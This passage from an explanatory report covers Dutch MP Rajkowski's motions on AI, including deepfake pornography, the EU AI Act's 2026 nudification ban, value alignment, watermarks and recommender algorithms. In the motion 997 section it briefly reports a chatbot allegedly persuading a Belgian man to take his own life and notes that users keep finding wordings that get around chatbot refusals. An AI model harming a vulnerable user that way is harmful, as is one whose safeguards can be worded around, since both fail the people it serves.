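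The House had evidently adopted it by 11 February, when MPs asked in written questions how the government would carry it out and said they wanted a ban as soon as possible (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The government stuck to studying a ban. In April, the minister replied that little was known about how effective a ban would be, which law it belonged in or how to enforce it, and that a European approach might work better than a national one (privacy-web.nl, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de oproep van experts*, 2026).

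Not everyone in the House thought a new law was the answer. In *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, Beckerman (2026) argued in March that weak enforcement was more of a problem than missing legislation, and pointed to administrative orders that could force illegal material offline within 24 hours if necessary. The researchers had reached a similar conclusion four years earlier.

By the autumn, several MPs had become victims of deepfake pornography, and fifteen women MPs called for an easy place to report it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Kamerleden slachtoffer van deepfakeporno, roep om meldpunt* (2026). The ministers had promised a reporting point for early 2024. On 9 October, Rajkowski joined Kröger, Van der Plas and colleagues in putting written questions to three ministers (*Deepfake pornografie van vrouwelijke politici*, 2026).

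### The EU ban of December 2026

The EU eventually introduced the ban as an addition to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Its member states backed a ban on 13 March 2026 and the European Parliament did so on 26 March, as the minister told the Tweede Kamer in April. The ban has applied since 2 December.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes two provisions. One prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other applies the same prohibition to AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

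*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that a general image generator can stay on the market if its provider has adequate technical safeguards against such material, such as abuse detection. That largely solves the problem with motion 118. The prohibition depends on what a system produces and whether the person agreed, so it does not cover satire or brain scans. It also vindicates part of Rajkowski's position, since the EU accepted that lawmakers should act against tools as well as the people who misuse them. There is no sign that her motion influenced the EU text, and the Dutch government was still studying the matter after the Council and Parliament had each taken a position.

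The political half of her motion has been less successful, because the new prohibition doesn't cover non-sexual fake videos of candidates. Those fall under the AI Act's labelling duty, which the cabinet had preferred all along. On the same day, 2 December, a grace period ended for generative AI systems already on the market before August 2026, and their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The maximum fine is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

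Enforcement looks about as hard as the ministers predicted in 2023. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the Netherlands isn't ready to do much to enforce it yet. Making a sexual deepfake without consent is already a crime there, but to act against Dutch providers under the AI Act, the country first needs an implementing law. That law is due during 2027 and will make the data protection authority the supervisor. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the authority plans to have 31 people, including lawyers and managers, working on AI supervision next year for an estimated 150,000 AI systems, and that its funding isn't settled. By the end of October, Offlimits had received ten times as many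 reports of AI nude images as in all of 2023, when motion 118 asked for a bill.

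## Rules for AI and algorithms

Rajkowski expected most AI to do the Netherlands good, but she saw deepfakes as an exception. She asked for a House debate on AI so that MPs would discuss the benefits as well as the dangers. She wanted the rules to come from the EU.

### The debate she asked for

The Committee for Digital Affairs held the debate on 25 January 2023 to discuss the cabinet's response to *Opgave AI*, a 500-page report from 2021 by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions. According to the Tweede Kamer, four MPs took part, including the chair. The WRR expected AI to have as lasting an effect on society as electricity, and made ten recommendations.

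That day, less than two months after ChatGPT became public, the newspaper *AD* carried an opinion piece that Rajkowski and her VVD colleague Mariëlle Paul had submitted and ChatGPT had written in full. They wanted to show how advanced the technology already was and that people could not tell real from fake. State secretary Van Huffelen asked ChatGPT an MP's question about the data protection authority's capacity, read out its long answer and remarked that it said nothing at all.

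Rajkowski saw the largest gains in care and medicine. She mentioned robots, such as the robot seal Paro, that can keep people company at home, and said AI could already sometimes diagnose an illness better than a doctor. She also said that 60% of medicines were no longer made in laboratories but "in systems". She gave no source, and the claim can't be literally true, because a medicine designed on a computer still has to go through a laboratory. Perhaps she meant that software helped design them.

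Rajkowski thought the Netherlands was held back partly by fear, because organisations often don't dare to share data even when privacy law allows it. She described a man who had built an AI tool to relieve the courts of simple cases. Organisations refused him the data even though he had approval at every level, up to the supervisor. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister and a member of the VVD, understood the refusals, since an organisation that shares nothing has at least done nothing wrong. She suggested that the data protection authority could reassure organisations about what the law allows. Van Huffelen also wanted government bodies to share more data when it helps citizens, but she considered some caution reasonable after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

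Rajkowski also asked about regulatory sandboxes. Adriaansens explained that in a sandbox, a supervisor and an AI developer work out together how a new system can comply with the law. The cabinet wanted compulsory reports on the outcome so that companies outside the sandbox could learn from it. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, though the EU has postponed the original deadline of August 2026.

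### Why she looked to Brussels

Rajkowski said some lists, which she did not name, ranked the Netherlands third in the world in AI, behind China and the United States. She thought the country would never match their investment, so it should concentrate on what it and Europe were good at, which in her view was norms and values. She argued that if the Netherlands persuaded Brussels to adopt its standards, and companies elsewhere followed EU rules to keep access to the European market (the "Brussels effect"), those standards would spread well beyond the country. Separate Dutch rules, in her view, would only add bureaucracy and slow innovation.

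This is a sound argument for European rules. It gives less support to her other claim, that a Dutch lead in AI would protect small firms and residents from the data power of the US and China, because rules can restrain an American platform without creating a Dutch alternative.

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, who chaired the debate and also spoke in it, tested the idea by asking whether a country would be free to protect human rights better than the AI Act did. Adriaansens answered that stricter national rules would harm the Dutch position in the long run, and that the cabinet should persuade other member states instead. Rajkowski's position has the same drawback, because a country that regulates only through Brussels has to accept what the other members will agree to.

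### Her three requests

Rajkowski asked Adriaansens to press for three rules in Europe. The first was that people should always know when they are talking to a system rather than a person, both in commercial settings and with government. The European Commission had already included such a requirement in its April 2021 proposal. Adriaansens pointed out that it would not apply where this was obvious from the context, and admitted that this was a grey area.

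The duty has applied since August 2026, with that exception. Anyone who suspects a company of passing off a chatbot as an employee can complain to a regulator. Rajkowski credited Dutch negotiators with getting a complaints procedure into the act. For now, a complaint may not achieve much, because the Netherlands still has no law implementing the act.

She also wanted more cooperation with like-minded countries such as Singapore, Japan and Canada. The WRR had recommended "AI diplomacy", and she asked what the cabinet was doing about it. Adriaansens listed talks with the Americans on standards, work in the OECD and UNESCO, a conference on military AI the following month and negotiations on an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation. Rajkowski said later that halfway through the list she had thought "never mind". The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in 2024, and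 the EU, Canada and Japan have signed it.

Her third request, which she also made on behalf of the Party for the Animals, was to pursue "value alignment". This means making an AI system act according to human values. Developers mostly attempt it through training, for instance by having people rate a system's answers and rewarding the system for answers like those rated highly. This doesn't settle whose values count, or whether a system that behaves well in training will also do so in unforeseen situations.

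Rajkowski called it a difficult term and said it could ensure that advanced AI keeps acting on values "we" find important. She said that how to build those values in was an important question. She also said that when AI has a large impact on people, their surroundings and society, ethical guidance has to come beforehand, and companies should not simply be able to put the technology on the market. The problem she identified is real, but she did not propose a solution or say which values she meant, who should choose them or how anyone would check the result.

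Adriaansens thanked her for an "innovative suggestion" and promised to take it into the EU negotiations. But the promise was missing from the list of commitments the chair read out at the end, which the House uses to hold ministers to their word, and nobody objected. The AI Act mentions alignment with human intent only in a recital (an explanatory passage) about the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of those models have had to assess and reduce such risks. This requirement comes closest to what Rajkowski wanted, but there is no sign that it resulted from her request.

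For other AI systems, the act's nearest equivalent to advance guidance is its rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Providers will have to manage risks and show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies can still do much of what Rajkowski wanted to prevent.

### Engineers, flower carts and a coordination centre

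The WRR had proposed a certificate for working with AI. After talking to Marieke Kootte and Vandana Dwarka, two mathematicians at Delft University of Technology, Rajkowski wanted to go further. Kootte and Dwarka argued for a profession of AI engineers whose training and exams would cover norms, values and human rights as well as code. Adriaansens replied that the Dutch AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 companies, public bodies and research institutions, was developing a certificate called "AI for business and government", and that she would ask the technical universities for their ideas.

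Rajkowski was content with this, although the certificate was for professionals who use AI at work or make decisions about it, not for the people who build it. The AI Act did not create such a profession either. As adopted in 2024, it requires organisations to ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it, which is a much lighter demand.

The data protection authority had just begun coordinating the supervision of algorithms, and Rajkowski worried that a single authority would apply the same test to every use. She had visited a flower auction that used AI to drive its flower carts, and noted that this affects human rights less than other uses do. In her view, the authority would need to know the sector as well as privacy law.

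The flower cart is a good example because someone who inspects machines is better placed than an official trained in privacy law to judge whether it can run into a worker. Van Huffelen agreed that other supervisors should become active in their own fields. The data protection authority received an extra €1 million for the task in 2023, rising to €3.6 million in 2024, and Van Huffelen promised to review after a year whether that was enough.

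The Netherlands has since moved in the direction Rajkowski wanted. In November 2024 the data protection authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the cabinet to let existing inspectorates keep supervising the products they know, such as toys and medical devices, when those products contain AI. The data protection authority would supervise most of the remaining high-risk uses. It has a small AI staff and could hardly develop expertise in every field itself.

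Rajkowski was less critical of the cabinet than her PVV colleague Van Weerdenburg, who called its response to the WRR window dressing. The WRR had recommended a coordination centre for AI. The cabinet refused, saying that consultation between ministries and the AI Coalition already served that purpose, and Rajkowski sided with the cabinet. Yet around that time she was one of two rapporteurs tracing government spending on digital policy for the committee. They had chosen AI as a manageable example, but even listing the policies and programmes that dealt with it proved laborious, which was a fairly strong argument for the centre.

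Van Weerdenburg requested a two-minute debate so she could table motions. Rajkowski replied that she saw no need for one, then complimented the ministers.

### Motion 997 and the question of prompts

Rajkowski's tone had changed by the two-minute debate on 28 March 2023, where she tabled a motion. *Kunstmatige intelligentie*, the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, shows that she opened with things chatbots had recently told users, such as "I want to be human". She also referred to that morning's report in *De Telegraaf* about a Belgian who had taken his own life, allegedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. These examples had alarmed her, though she still believed that AI could help with staff shortages, care and perhaps the climate.

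Motion 997 asked the cabinet to list the harm that AI could do to Dutch society. It also asked ministers to talk to organisations about what they were doing to reduce the risks before the AI Act applied, and to report by the summer. Adriaansens shared the concern and left the motion to the judgement of the House.

Van Weerdenburg asked what users had typed before the chatbots produced these sentences. She suggested that someone might have told a chatbot it was a person trapped inside a computer and asked how it felt about that. Rajkowski granted that this could well be so, but said the output should fit "our norms and values" whatever the prompt, and that a chatbot should refuse a request for a discriminatory algorithm. Van Weerdenburg agreed, but warned against talking as if AI could already think for itself. Rajkowski replied that the input always matters, including the underlying data: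 "garbage in, garbage out".

Both had a point. A leading prompt explains why a chatbot writes that it wants to be human, and writing so isn't evidence that it does. But this explanation doesn't help a vulnerable user who takes the chatbot seriously, and a company that offers a chatbot to the public can expect strange prompts.

Rajkowski's standard was more concrete than anything she had said about value alignment in January, and very hard to meet. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Refusing isn't always right either, because a researcher may need a discriminatory algorithm to test whether an auditor can detect one. Dutch norms are also not a fixed list, and the VVD and the PVV disagree about them. She told Van Weerdenburg that her motion was about this standard, but motion 997 sets no standard for output. The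 AI Act has no general rule of this kind either.

A week later, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz replaced motion 997 with an amended text, no. 1002, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2023). Rajkowski also signed the D66 MP's amended motion, no. 1003, *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski* (2023), which points to the value of generative AI for government work as well as its risks. The original version had asked the cabinet for an overall vision on the subject.

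The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) shows that motion no. 1003 passed on 4 April with only Groep Van Haga, a small right-wing group, voting against. Motion no. 1002 appears to have passed by the same margin. The cabinet published its vision on generative AI in January 2024. The document also discussed the technology's risks, and so covered part of the subject of motion no. 997, about half a year after the summer deadline.

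### Watermarks for AI output

On 6 July 2023 Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz put two more requests to the House, both aimed at the final negotiations on the AI Act. In *Motie van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Rajkowski*, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) wanted the government to ask the EU presidency to put compulsory watermarks on the agenda. They were concerned that generative AI gets facts wrong and attributes the errors to news media that never published them.

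The motion covers only AI-generated text and images that draw on copyrighted sources. This limit is awkward because developers train large models on enormous amounts of copyrighted material. The rule would apply either to nearly everything such a model produces or, if someone had to show which works it had used, to almost nothing.

Van Huffelen advised against the motion. In the Tweede Kamer's debate record, *Desinformatie en onlineplatformen*, she said that compulsory watermarks were not yet technically possible and that people can get around one by photographing the image. The draft AI Act already required some form of marking, which she considered a different matter. Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that the cabinet only had to push in the right direction and could leave the technical solution to engineers.

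The House adopted the motion that same day. The groups in favour held 108 of the 150 seats and included the VVD, D66 and the left-wing parties, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Desinformatie en onlineplatformen*. Although it was in the coalition, the Christian democratic CDA voted against the motion, along with the PVV and three smaller groups on the right.

The AI Act went further than the motion by requiring AI output to be marked regardless of copyright. But Van Huffelen's technical doubts still apply, especially to text, where rewriting a few sentences can remove a watermark.

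### Disruptive recommender algorithms

The other motion concerned recommender algorithms, the software that selects the posts or videos an online platform shows each user. Rajkowski had made her case on 14 June, in a committee debate she had again requested. She argued that platforms earn more when people keep scrolling and that extreme content keeps them scrolling, so the algorithms push it even to people who have shown no interest in it. The intelligence services had warned that this endangered democracy in the long run. She added that Russia and China use social media to influence debates and elections in other countries.

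Her solution was to leave legal posts alone and regulate how far platforms spread them, so that extremism would not get what she called a "megaphone". She also rejected a D66 proposal to have platforms verify users' identities, because people with questions about their health or sexuality, and dissidents abroad, need anonymity. This sounded unusual from a VVD member. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of that debate, Van Weerdenburg said she had briefly thought that Rajkowski had swapped speeches with her neighbour, and a Labour MP thanked the VVD for guarding the rule of law.

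Rajkowski wanted algorithms to be "neutral", but any way of ordering posts on a platform favours someone. Even showing the newest posts first favours people who post all day. An MP for Forum for Democracy asked whether extreme posts might spread simply because many people agree with them, and wanted to see the research. Rajkowski referred to studies of YouTube in which a viewer with no viewing history reached fairly extreme videos after a few clicks, and suggested inviting the researchers. She said that work had begun some years earlier, and platforms change their algorithms constantly.

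By the morning of 6 July she had narrowed the proposal. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of that day's committee debate, she wanted to ban algorithms that deliberately radicalise people, but did not object to recommender algorithms as such or to showing more political content to people who like it. This narrower ban is easier to defend, but a company can also evade it more easily by saying that it designed its algorithm to hold attention and never intended to radicalise anyone.

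That evening, in *Motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (no. 193), Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the cabinet to push in Europe for a ban on "disruptive" recommender algorithms, for example through the AI Act. The motion doesn't define "disruptive" and leaves out intent.

Van Huffelen advised against this motion too. She said the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, already dealt with the problem and would start to apply to the largest platforms in August, so it was too early to call it inadequate. Rajkowski said she was confused, because she had taken written answers from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties in June as confirmation that the law offered no remedy. In her reading, the DSA let supervisors look at algorithms but did not specify what they should look for. Van Huffelen invited her to hold the motion until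 the negotiations were further along, but Rajkowski feared that would be too late.

Van Huffelen was largely right about the content of the DSA. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including recommender systems, pose to public debate, elections and public security. Rajkowski was right that this is not a ban. Platforms have considerable choice in how they reduce a risk, and a supervisor has to show that they did too little.

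The House adopted motion 193 with the support of the same groups that voted for the watermark motion. That day it also passed a motion by GroenLinks and Labour for European legislation on recommender algorithms that rely on clicks and interactions, a much broader category than the one Rajkowski wanted to ban. Van Huffelen had left that motion to the judgement of the House, and the CDA voted for it. Rajkowski seems to have lost the support of the cabinet and the CDA because her motion used the word "ban".

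The cabinet resigned the next day over asylum policy, but stayed on as a caretaker and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act. The final act does not ban disruptive recommender algorithms. It also leaves out the European Parliament's proposal, which Van Huffelen had mentioned in the debate, to class the recommender systems of the largest platforms as high-risk. The act does prohibit AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and causes significant harm, but it would be difficult to prove that a feed showing users gradually more extreme videos does this.

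That leaves the DSA, which Van Huffelen preferred. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender system, broke that law. The case concerns harm to users from compulsive use, not radicalisation.
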